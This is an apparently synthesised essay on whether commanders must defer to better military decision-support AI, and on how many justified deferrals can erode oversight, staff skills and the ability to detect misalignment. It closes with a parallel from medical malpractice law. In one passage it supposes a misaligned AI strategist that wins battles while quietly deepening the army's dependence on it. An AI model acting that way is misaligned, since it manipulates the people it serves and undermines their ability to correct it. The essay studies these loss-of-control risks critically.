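# Case-by-case duties to defer to military AI and the gradual loss of human control

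## The duty to take better advice, and the worry about where it leads

Armed forces increasingly plan operations with decision-support systems, software that ranks, predicts or recommends while a human formally decides. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists identifying enemy forces, routing units and drafting courses of action among the tasks such systems can now assist with. As the advice improves, it raises the ethical question of whether a commander must take it when it is better than her own judgment. A second question is what happens to an armed force if its commanders always do.

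Suppose a commander must capture a town that controls a river crossing. Her staff's plan sends infantry through the streets, and she expects it to result in 120 deaths. The AI system recommends leading with tanks, which armies usually keep out of towns because infantry can destroy them at close range. That plan has an expected death toll of 100. Either plan should succeed. She and her staff have gone through the AI's plan, and none of them can see why it works. The tanks come from an example in the philosopher Thomas Simpson's chapter *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, which ends by defending a duty to comply in cases much like hers.

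### The case for deference

Deference means acting on the AI's recommendation because the AI made it, even when one's own judgment differs. An override is a human decision to reject or change the recommendation.

1. A commander pursuing a justified objective must choose the available means with the lowest expected cost in lives, unless a weightier moral reason forbids it.
2. The AI's plan would take the town as surely as the staff's plan, at an expected cost of 100 lives instead of 120.
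3. The commander has good reason to trust that estimate, because the AI's record in comparable disagreements is better than her own.
4. Her failure to see why the plan works is not a weightier moral reason. It cannot justify twenty deaths.
5. So she ought to adopt the AI's plan.

This is a case-by-case duty. The facts of one decision fix it, and last month's decisions and next year's have no bearing.

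Premise 1 resembles an earlier principle in the ethics of drones. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, anyone who orders someone to accomplish a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. Strawser concluded that armed forces acting justly must use drones wherever drones can do the work of crewed aircraft. A plan is also a means, so the principle easily extends to the commander's choice of plan.

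Strawser allowed that strong enough reasons can override his principle, and he thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough. Erich Riesen replies in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA) that anyone who accepts the argument for drones should accept it for autonomous weapons too, once these follow the laws of war as reliably as systems under human control. Strawser's principle also protects only the soldiers who receive the order, whereas some of the twenty lives might be civilian, so Premise 1 is broader than anything he defended.

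Some defence writers go further. In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, calls it "morally imperative" for democracies to field autonomous weapons. Hammes argues that failing to use them in a major war would lead to many military and civilian deaths, and perhaps defeat. The argument depends on scale, because no one can steer thousands of drones one at a time. Hammes thinks it was right to refuse such weapons in the slower drone campaigns of earlier decades, when analysts and lawyers had days to study a target.

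The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The commander herself thinks the tank plan is more dangerous; otherwise it would not surprise her. So the figure of 100 has to come from the system's record. Suppose the tank plan would lead to 90 deaths if the system's assessment is correct and 140 if it is not, and that the system has been right in four out of five such disagreements. The expected number of deaths is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 140 = 100. Deferring is the better choice as long as the system has more than a 40 percent chance of being right. At 40 percent, both plans have an expected 120 deaths. Deferring can therefore make sense even if the system is wrong fairly often, but somebody has to know roughly how often it is wrong.

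That is hard to find out in war. Simpson points out that exercises do not settle it, because a training opponent is not the enemy, and a real enemy adapts. Once the tanks go in, no one can learn whether 120 soldiers would have died under the infantry plan. The totals also don't show which soldiers die. A surprising plan moves danger from some soldiers to others, so the hundred dead may include tank crews who would have survived the staff's plan. Simpson thinks such a shift may be justified if it lowers the overall risk or makes success more likely.

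### Advice that looks wrong

A cautious commander might compromise by following the AI when she understands its plan and otherwise trusting her staff. Simpson uses the board game Go to show what she would lose by doing this.

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, baffled commentators. Fan Hui, who was the reigning European champion when AlphaGo beat him the year before, explained that humans never play there "because it's bad". AlphaGo had estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would play it. Later commentary treated it as the move that won the game, and AlphaGo won the series four games to one.

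Simpson calls this property "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military systems to have it. Some recommendations will match what the commander would have done, and some will improve on her plan a little. The largest gains should come from plans that look wasteful or reckless to a trained officer, since an enemy with similar training will not expect them. If she follows only the advice she understands, she will reject those plans.

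*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) makes this a general rule, arguing that the more creative an AI's plan is, the less a commander will understand why it works. As a human precedent, it cites Ulysses Grant's 1863 plan to cut his army loose from its supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and the city fell. The paper adds that asking an AI to explain itself may not help, because it can generate a plausible story that has little to do with the computation behind the plan. It proposes instead to give the same problem to several independently developed AI systems and call in a human when their answers diverge, much as artillery units compare independent calculations before they fire. The commander would then rely on a plan because it had passed this check, whether or not she understood it. The obvious weakness is that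 systems trained on similar data could make the same error, and their agreement would hide it.

Go is also an easier test than war. It has fixed rules, a board that both players can see and an undisputed result, and AlphaGo could play against itself thousands of times to learn what wins. War offers none of this. A brilliant plan and a terrible one look the same to the commander because both contradict what she knows, and she doesn't know the AI as Sherman knew Grant.

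Simpson therefore concludes that if the AI's plan will better achieve the objective while keeping down the risk to soldiers and civilians, and the armed force knows this, commanders "have a duty to comply with that recommendation". A patient who wants to understand her own care may refuse a machine's better treatment because the risk is her own, but a commander who refused a better plan for the same reason would be risking other people's lives.

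Philosophers of knowledge have a parallel dispute about belief. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the track-record argument that if a source reliably outperforms you, blending in your own reasoning tends to lower your accuracy, so the source's verdict should replace your reasons altogether. Lange rejects this and treats the AI's output as one weighty reason among others. In practice the two views differ less than they seem to, because Lange's user still defers by default. She holds back if the question lies outside the AI's validated domain, if the AI shows bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if she has evidence that the AI plausibly missed. If none of these applies, she follows the AI's advice and sends in the tanks. But she has to be able to tell whether any of them applies, and Lange worries that experts who defer consistently will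 lose the skill to check.

### The cumulative worry

The argument on the other side can grant everything above about the town. Its subject is the hundredth such decision.

1. If the AI gives better advice than commanders do, the case-by-case duty to defer will arise again and again, in most decisions where the two disagree.
2. People who defer routinely get less practice at deciding, and an armed force has less reason to pay for staffs whose plans it does not use.
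3. The human alternative therefore gets worse. This strengthens the case for deferring next time and raises the cost of going back.
4. People need those same skills and staffs in order to notice that the AI has gone wrong.
5. So a series of decisions, each correct on its own facts, can leave an armed force unable to question its AI, to fight without it, or to discover that it has become dangerous.
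6. Nobody will have chosen this outcome, because no single decision put it on the scales.

The first thing at stake is oversight, which is people's ability to understand, question and stop what an AI system does. Military writers describe it by the human's place in a loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can watch and intervene, and a human off the loop does none of these. The commander in the example is in the loop, but that alone guarantees little oversight. Simpson imagines a ship's defence system that must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds while an operator, who is in the loop but decides nothing, holds down a button to authorise it. Planning is slower, but *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that decision-support systems encourage "de facto deference" and shorten the time for questioning their outputs. The same pressure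 exists outside the military. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) says that reviewers at AI companies who face too much AI-generated work must either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to more AI.

Fallback capacity means the people, skills, data and procedures needed to decide competently without the AI. In the example, it is the staff who wrote the infantry plan. Budget cuts erode this capacity, and so does deskilling, in which people lose skills through lack of practice once a machine does the work.

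Another concern is the ability to notice misalignment, which is an AI system pursuing something other than what its users or makers intend. A misaligned strategist might recommend plans that win battles but also deepen the army's reliance on it. A commander who cannot tell why the tanks work would not be able to detect this. The worry applies even if the AI never seizes power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose this without any AI gaining it.

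Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs, makes matters worse. Unlike the commander in the example, who defers after careful thought, someone with automation bias has stopped checking. Good systems seem to encourage this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more such errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Their own experiment gives more reason for hope. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft and then offered them advice from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the public barely responded to that information. Training may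 well explain the difference, though the study cannot prove it. But in the rounds that measured automation bias, the cadets could check the advice against visible features of the aircraft, whereas a commander has no comparable way to check a plan that no one understands.

Premise 3 describes a ratchet, a series of steps in which each makes the next more likely and going back more costly. The kind at issue here needs three conditions:

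- each step is justified when taken alone;
- each step makes the next one likelier;
- each step makes reversal dearer.

Without the first condition, the only problem is bad decisions, which better decisions would fix. If steps do not lead to further steps, deference stays occasional. If reversal stays easy, an armed force can go back when something looks wrong.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show mathematically how reliance and loss of skill can reinforce each other. Their model tracks a person's skill and the share of tasks they delegate to an AI. Skill grows with practice and decays without it, while the share rises when the AI does better work than the person and falls when it does worse. The model has two stable endpoints, one with full skill and no delegation, the other with full delegation and no skill. With the paper's default settings,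 someone exactly as skilled as the AI keeps improving if they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and drifts into dependence if they start by delegating more. A more capable AI makes dependence easier to fall into, and results can improve for a while on the way. Dependence gives worse results in the long run because the model assumes that a person who keeps practising eventually overtakes the AI. If the AI were better than any general, dependence would not have this disadvantage, and the loss of skill would matter only if the AI failed or turned out to be misaligned.

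Real institutions can show the pattern too. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) finds that American welfare algorithms drift in one direction and that changes are harder to reverse than to make. It traces both problems to how agencies set the systems up. The ratchet occurs where a system's output leads to sanctions, people check only that output or check nothing meaningfully, and the rules increasingly incorporate the system. In AFST, a child-welfare screening tool, staff oversight at the input stage and published data on how often staff overrode recommendations together blocked the drift. A ratchet is therefore not inevitable, and it does not by itself make the loss of control permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system and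 institutions that can revise the arrangement.

The case for deference and the cumulative worry can both be sound, because the first concerns a single decision and the second concerns the effect of many such decisions on the people who make them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make both points in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They write that failing to adopt superior military AI "may appear irresponsible", yet that adopting it leads towards a loss of human authority that people may not detect in time. The two arguments conflict only over whether one decision's small contribution to that loss could ever outweigh twenty lives, and so fall under the exception in the first premise for deference.

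Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov distrusted a warning system that showed five American missiles on their way, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Neither always deferring to the system nor always trusting one's own judgment would have worked in both cases. Courts, hospitals, armed forces and AI companies now face versions of the commander's choice. Their experience helps test the premises that the advice saves as many lives as its record suggests and that people who have stopped making decisions can start again.

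## How justified steps can add up to a bad result

The cumulative worry depends on the claim that a series of decisions can end badly even though each of them was correct. Two thought experiments and the closure of a railway line, all older than modern AI, suggest how this might happen, though it is hard to see how a series of improvements could leave things worse than they were at the start.

### One person over time

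In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, so close together that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring ones. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes before the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays put or moves up one setting for $10,000, but "he may never retreat".

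Each week the trade looks good, since he gets $10,000 for a change he cannot feel. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to get back to 0. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such preferences intransitive.

The man knows from the start how the series ends, so ignorance does not explain his mistake. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, attributes it to which settings the man compares. If his only options were 799 and 800, moving to 800 for the extra $10,000 would be sensible. But he could also have stopped at 300, and 800 may be a bad bargain compared with that. Because he judges each setting only against the one before it, his baseline rises every time he turns up the dial.

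An armed force could make the same mistake. After ten years of deferring to an AI, its commanders would compare the AI's next plan with whatever their current staff could produce, and the AI's plan would easily be better. They would not compare their position with the one they had ten years earlier, when the staff was in practice and the force could still manage without the AI.

### Many people at once

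*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a case in which the steps are spread over many people. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

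Parfit holds that these Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they did before, and he offers two explanations. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little suffering to a thousand lives, which is a great deal in total. The second is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act makes no difference by itself. He prefers to rely on the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it.

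The choice between them matters when someone acts alone. Parfit imagines a morning when only one torturer turns up, and the victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns of the switch would have produced. This man's button press has the same effect as the 501st turn on an ordinary day. Parfit is inclined to think the man acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, because the man belongs to no group that causes the suffering. If they are right, a commander who defers once does nothing wrong if deferring is rare in the army, but may share in a wrong if everyone defers.

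### A fallback that nobody paid to keep

The economist Alfred Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966) starts from a real case in Ithaca, New York. In the 1950s a passenger railway served the town in all seasons and all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable. People went by car, bus or plane when conditions were good and took the train only when they were bad. Fares did not cover the railway's costs. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reports that the company closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the town's commuters.

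The travellers decided only about single trips, while the company had to decide whether to keep the whole line and could judge demand only by ticket sales. Those sales did not measure how much people valued knowing that there would be a train in the next snowstorm. Each trip by car slightly weakened the case for keeping the line, although the driver assumed that the train would still be there.

Alfred Kahn proposed a test of whether the closure was a mistake, based on how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If residents would have pledged more than they actually spent on tickets, the market had failed. Kahn judged that they would have, but he relied on introspection, which is thin evidence. If they would not have pledged more, the company was right to close the line, however much they missed it afterwards.

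A planning staff that is slower and less able than the AI is like the railway. Commanders would badly want it if the AI failed, but a budget office that counts only the plans they use will conclude that nobody needs it. Like the railway, the staff may still not be worth its cost. That depends on how much the armed force would pay in advance to have it available when the AI fails, a question that commanders never face when they decide case by case whether to defer.

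### Counting the harm in each step

A critic can reply that in all these cases somebody has assessed the steps wrongly. If a step brings harm closer, its assessment should include that harm. Some of the steps then turn out to be unjustified.

The self-torturer would give up more than $10 million to undo a thousand steps. If pain adds up, the average step harms him more than the $10,000 it pays can make up for, so at least some steps leave him worse off, even though he cannot feel which ones.

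The reasoning is general. Let V(k) stand for how well things are expected to go, measured in lives, if commanders defer k times and then stop. The effect of 50 deferrals is the sum of the effects of each:

V(50) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(50) − V(49)]

If the left side is negative, at least one bracket on the right must be negative too. Someone could reject this conclusion for pain by denying that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Parfit points out that they would then have to give up the principle that if one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, the first is at least as bad as the third. This objection doesn't work for deaths, because anyone can count them.

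Suppose that each of the 50 deferrals saves 20 lives, as in the example of the town, for a total of 1,000. One of them, equally likely to be any of the 50, triggers a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Perhaps after that deferral the force can no longer plan without the AI, and the AI later fails in the middle of a war. The first deferral has a 1-in-50 chance of being the trigger, so it adds 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200 expected deaths while saving 20 lives, and there was never a duty to take it. For the town, the AI's plan leads to 100 + 200 = 300 expected deaths, compared with 120 for the staff's plan. Under the principle that a commander must choose the means with the fewest expected deaths, she must send in the infantry.

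Waiting to see how things go does not help. If the disaster would be obvious at once and 25 deferrals have passed without it, the 26th has a 1-in-25 chance of being the trigger and an expected loss of 400 lives. If the damage would stay hidden, she learns nothing from an uneventful record, and the expected loss from the 26th deferral is 200 lives, the same as from the first.

The same arithmetic can favour deference. Suppose the series has only a probability *p* of containing any trigger. Each deferral then has an expected loss of 200*p* lives, which is less than the 20 it saves whenever *p* is below 10 percent. The threshold is the same for the whole series, since the 1,000 lives saved must outweigh an expected loss of 10,000*p*. At 5 percent, commanders ought to defer all 50 times and accept the risk. Advocates of military AI can therefore accept the whole calculation and dispute only the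 value of *p*.

We still have to include small probabilities when we add up risks. Parfit says we may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But if nuclear engineers ignored a one-in-a-million daily chance of catastrophe for every component of every reactor, there would fairly soon be a catastrophe.

The sum should count the difference each act makes, which can differ from the act's share of the total. In another of Parfit's examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. Four are already willing, and a fifth could save ten other people elsewhere. If she joins the four anyway, her equal share of the rescue is twenty lives, more than the ten she could have saved elsewhere. But her joining makes the outcome worse, because the ten die and the miners would have been saved without her.

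### Where the reply runs out

The person who decides often will not face the consequences. If the commander retires before the disaster, her record will show only the lives she saved. That gives her a career reason to defer, but it does not change her duty, because 200 expected deaths count the same whoever is in command when they occur. She also cannot count on her successors to rebuild the staff if they need it. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2003) responds to a similar argument in politics, that if we can stop now we will be able to stop later, by pointing out that there is "a different 'we' involved". The people who decide later will have their own aims and face different trade-offs. The commander has to estimate what they will actually do, and the figure of 200 expected deaths includes that estimate.

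Harms that nobody can see are harder to weigh. If such a harm has known odds, like the cancer risk from a small dose of radiation, she can still count it. But she may have no idea of the odds. In the example, deferring is right if the chance of triggering the disaster is below 1 in 500, because 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20. The AI's record shows how its plans compare with hers, but not whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. If she has no evidence of a danger, she can defer without blame, and so can each of her colleagues, even if the series of decisions is heading for disaster. So the puzzle remains, at least for the individual. The armed force has less of an excuse, since it could learn a good deal by making its staffs plan without the AI and seeing how they do.

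A commander may still have a legal duty to defer to the AI even after future deaths are counted. Suppose a military court asks only whether she chose the plan with the fewest expected deaths in this operation. It would hold her responsible for the twenty extra deaths and treat the future 10,000 as irrelevant. The law would then require her to do something that she morally ought not to do, and only a change in the rule, or in how courts read it, would fix this.

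Some moral views deliberately leave out the long-term cost. They hold that a commander owes her own soldiers a protection she does not owe to people in general, including the unknown victims of a later disaster, much as a doctor has special duties to the patient in the room. Taken strictly, this would oblige her to defer even if she were certain that 10,000 people would die as a result, which few would accept. A milder version gives the unknown victims less weight. Because 200 later deaths are weighed against 20 among her soldiers, she would have a duty to defer only if each later victim counted for less than a tenth as much as a soldier. It is also doubtful that the 20 are identifiable, since she cannot say which soldiers would die only under the infantry plan, and the tank plan will kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Many of the later victims may be soldiers too, with the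 same claim on whoever commands them.

Parfit's work suggests one more exception, in which even a complete count favours each deferral. Suppose an army will lose its ability to plan without the AI if it defers 50 times in a year, and that this loss will lead to the 10,000 deaths. Sixty commanders are each about to defer once. If one of them refuses, the other 59 deferrals will still be enough to cause the loss, so her refusal leads to 20 more deaths and doesn't prevent the 10,000. The same is true for each of the others. Yet if any 11 refused, 220 more people would die as a result of their refusals, but the 10,000 deaths would be prevented. The sum of steps does not rule this out, because it adds up deferrals made one after another, while each of these commanders compares 60 deferrals with 59.

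In Parfit's simplest case of this kind, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. The commanders have a better excuse than the shooters, since each deferral also saves twenty people. Parfit advises people to ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting together, and whether they could persuade it to do so. One commander can seldom persuade the other 59, but someone above them could give an order.

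### Following a policy

Under such an order, the army would judge which general practice works out best over all the cases, rather than which choice is best in each one, and would expect commanders to follow that practice.

Quinn similarly advised the self-torturer to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But if he planned to stop at 300, he will still prefer 301 when he gets there. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* notes that, under the prevailing theory of rational choice, he must not give up something he prefers all things considered. Portmore argues in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that moving up can satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put every time, and still sometimes not be what he ought to do.

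White raises a different objection, that a man who drifted up to 1,000 without ever making a plan has broken no resolution but has surely gone wrong in the same way. White discusses Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's view that the pattern as a whole can be irrational even if no single step is, but thinks it gives the man too little guidance about what to do this week. He suggests that the man should act as if he had made a sensible plan at the start, whether or not he did, and move up only if that step could have been part of such a plan. One way to find a sensible plan is to look for the highest setting that the man prefers to every lower one. If that is 300, he should stop there.

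Under White's rule, an armed force would judge each extension of deference against its position before it adopted the AI. The rule binds people only where they could have planned ahead, and it lapses if circumstances change in ways they could not reasonably have foreseen. For example, an army facing a much stronger enemy than it had expected could set the old plan aside.

A policy also allows options that no single decision offers. Always deferring in the 50 cases saves 1,000 lives but loses 10,000, while never deferring does neither. Suppose that staffs who decide every fifth case without the AI stay good enough to prevent the disaster. The force then defers 40 times and saves 800 lives, but on the other ten occasions a commander sets aside a plan that she has good reason to think would save twenty people.

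Critics call this reasoning rule worship. The policy exists to save lives, but in one of those ten cases, the commander can see that the AI's plan would save twenty and that one missed practice would hardly weaken her staff's skills. If breaking the policy would lead to more than twenty deaths in the long run, she would conclude that she should follow it just by judging her own case accurately, and the policy adds nothing. If it would not, the policy requires her to let people die for no benefit, which would be hard to explain to their families.

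The objection is right that the policy has victims. It gives up 200 lives in the example, and its defenders should say so. But the objection is wrong that a policy adds nothing to accurate judgment of single cases, because the sixty commanders could each judge their own case perfectly and still bring about the disaster. Judgments of single cases are also likely to err in one direction, because the commander has an estimate of the deaths at stake but not of the skill her staff is losing. People who have looked at the whole series can correct for this in advance.

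That advantage disappears if she reopens the question every time. Holton, in a British Academy paper on moral resolutions, contrasts two uses of the sentence "We don't torture". George W. Bush used it in 2005 to make a factual claim, which was false. Barack Obama used it in January 2009 to express a resolution. A government that decided afresh whether to torture each prisoner would not have made such a resolution.

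Still, a sensible policy would allow exceptions. A deferral that would save 500 people is worth making even if the expected loss is 200 lives. Volokh suggests a "rebuttable presumption" in areas where small changes tend to lead to larger ones. Under it, even a modest step would be refused unless its benefits were great, which in this example means saving more than 200 lives. This answers the rule-worship objection in the most extreme cases, but not in the ordinary ones, where twenty people die. It also creates a problem, because in war nearly every case looks exceptional to the person in charge of it, so someone other than the commander may have to decide which cases are exceptional.

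### Telling a real slope from an asserted one

All of this assumes that deferring now makes a later disaster more likely. If it doesn't, 200 lives are lost in the ten practice cases for no benefit. The cumulative worry is in this respect a slippery-slope argument, and such arguments have a poor reputation. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observed that because many of them are exaggerated, it is possible to "sneer at all slippery slope arguments".

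Volokh defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a decision you find appealing materially increases the probability that other people will bring about something you oppose. He thinks the metaphor hides the many ways this can happen, and that a person who predicts a slide should say how it would work.

One of Volokh's examples is a vote on street cameras. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition and 60 percent want cameras with it. Three in ten voters in each of the last two groups will vote no because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would then fail with 42 percent of the vote, but plain cameras would pass with 56 percent. Once the city has paid for the cameras, expense is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60 percent. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped to bring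 about what they opposed, though nobody's view of surveillance has changed. With other numbers, approving plain cameras would not lead to face recognition, so Volokh wants evidence about the mechanism.

Several of his mechanisms could apply to military deference:

| Mechanism | How it could extend deference | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | The force has already paid for the system and its data, so one more task costs little | Officials justify new uses mainly by how cheap they are |
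| Tolerance of small changes | Each new task seems too minor for senior officers to examine | The list of tasks grows, but nobody reviews the whole list |
| Mistaken evaluation | Officers credit the AI with successes that had other causes | Evaluations count lives saved but never test staffs without the AI |
| Shifts in power | Fewer officers have ever planned without the AI, so fewer defend the staffs | Such officers disappear from the posts that set budgets |

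Mistaken evaluation is especially likely when militaries defer to AI. Volokh warns that people overrate a policy when identifiable people feel its benefits deeply while its harms are diffuse or fall on people who are unaware of them. In this case, the benefit is a battle won with few casualties, and the harm is that the staff slowly gets worse at its work.

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* adds that steps in law and public policy usually need a justification, so it makes sense to ask whether the reason for one step also supports the next. "The AI's record is better than ours" supports deference on the next decision as much as on this one, and more strongly if the human record gets worse. By contrast, "No human could react in time" justifies automatic defence against missiles but not deference to an AI's plan for a battle next week.

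Even so, a reason that could lead people to go further won't necessarily do so. Volokh asks whether other people are likely to draw a line, and he accepts that some mechanisms work against a slide. He calls for historical studies, including of cases in which a slide seemed plausible but did not happen. AFST, the child-welfare screening tool, is one such case.

For the military version, the most useful evidence would come from testing staffs without the AI before they began to rely on it and again some years later, and comparing them with similar staffs that never adopted it. If only the staffs that used the AI got worse, each decision to defer would be weakening their skills and so strengthening the case for deferring again. The time and money needed to retrain them would show how hard it is to go back. A rise in deference alone would not be enough, because commanders would also defer more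 often to an AI that had improved.

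## Malpractice law when AI diagnoses better than doctors

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) describe how case-by-case duties to defer to AI could gradually erode human control in medicine. They examine American malpractice law, under which patients can sue a doctor whose work falls below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. They argue that courts could make medicine less safe in the long run by holding doctors to the best diagnosis available for each patient.

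### How a better machine becomes a legal duty

The argument starts from an AI that is measurably better than doctors at one kind of diagnosis. In the simplest case, it makes fewer errors of one type, such as missing tumours, without making more of the other, such as seeing tumours that are not there. Froomkin and colleagues mostly have radiology in mind, where a specialist reads scans and reports to the treating doctor. The AI would replace only the specialist.

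In 2019, AI that diagnoses better than doctors was largely a forecast. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The test was a simulation (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026), and generalists are an easier benchmark than specialists.

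Once such a system has proved itself, courts are likely to expect doctors to use it. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled that the tug T.J. Hooper, which had lost a coal barge in a storm, should have carried a working radio to receive weather warnings, even though tugs did not generally carry one. For a long time, doctors could defend themselves by showing that they had done what their colleagues did, but more and more states have dropped that protection. The law on X-rays changed within a generation. In 1910 a court in Washington State refused to treat the lack of an X-ray as decisive, and in 1928 one in Oregon accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough for a negligence case. AI could spread faster still, because a hospital can send scans to a computer elsewhere instead of buying a new machine.

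Courts can also continue to impose a duty after the evidence for it has weakened. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies during labour would halve deaths and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that hope, but the malpractice verdicts continued.

### Why doctors would stop overriding

A doctor who follows the AI and is wrong can say that she met the standard of care, but if she overrides it and is wrong, she has to explain to a jury why she preferred her own judgment to that of a more accurate system. Froomkin and colleagues call this a "terrible malpractice risk". They add that she would still be negligent if she followed a ludicrous diagnosis. The pressure to defer therefore matters most when the AI's answer is plausible but wrong, which is when a skilled second opinion is most useful. There is a precedent in aviation, where American courts may infer negligence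 if a pilot switches from autopilot to manual control in a crisis.

Experiments with mock jurors support this step. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) describes a study led by Brown University researchers in which people considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. The jurors were also less likely to hold radiologists liable for a reading that agreed with the AI's, according to Penn State, and they became more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, likewise write that American lay jurors are more likely to blame doctors who reject an AI's recommendation. Outcomes could differ in countries where court-appointed experts decide such cases.

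Mock trials cannot predict real verdicts, as AJMC (2026) notes about a later experiment by the Brown team. But doctors act on the verdicts they expect. Bettelheim (2026) has since brought the warning to a general audience in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. Doctors who believe the warning have a reason to defer to AI even if no court ever rules that way.

### How the expertise would disappear

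At first a hospital would pay for the AI and for the same number of doctors to check it, so its costs would rise. To save money, it would then give each doctor more scans to review per day, until doctors could catch little more than absurd mistakes but were still liable for the subtle ones. Froomkin and colleagues expect that either the doctors would rebel, or the cost of insuring them would offset much of the savings, or hospitals and insurers would take them out of the process. The median American radiologist earned about $400,000 in 2015, so a hospital could save a lot by removing radiologists from the process.

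The sequence would stop here if a doctor and an AI together remained better than the AI alone, because courts would then require both. Some evidence suggests they are better together today. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, cited by the legal scholar Amelie Berz in an article discussed below, found that groups of AI systems beat 85 percent of doctors, but that groups combining AI and humans did best because the two made different mistakes. Froomkin and colleagues accept that the combination may be better for a time. They think the problem returns once the AI alone does as well as the pair, and much of their argument depends on whether that happens.

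If it does, fewer people would train in the specialty, because students would avoid a field with no future and medical schools would spend their money elsewhere. Froomkin and colleagues report mixed early signs. In a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools, fear of AI put many students off radiology, but in 2017–2018 diagnostic radiology in the United States attracted its highest share of applicants since 2010. Doctors who stay in a specialty may also lose skill, as researchers have measured in colonoscopy.

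The shortage of radiologists would eventually affect the AI too. The systems that Froomkin and colleagues describe learn from scans labelled by panels of doctors. When a manufacturer releases a sharper scanner, a radiologist can read the new images with little trouble, but the AI needs a whole new set of labelled examples, and by then there may be few radiologists left to provide them.

Sometimes an old system can do the labelling. If doctors photograph the same patch of skin with the old camera and the new one, the old AI's diagnosis can serve as the label for the new picture. Doing this with CT scans would expose many patients to radiation twice. AI companies could instead employ radiologists to label the scans, but the average MRI scanner in 2013 was 11.4 years old, so the radiologists might wait years between labelling jobs. In the meantime, they would have to stay in practice by reading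 the same scans as an AI whose diagnoses everyone preferred to theirs.

Technical progress could remove this step more easily than the others, because a system that learns from fewer examples needs fewer doctors to label them. Someone would still have to test each new system against correct answers from another source.

### How errors would go unnoticed

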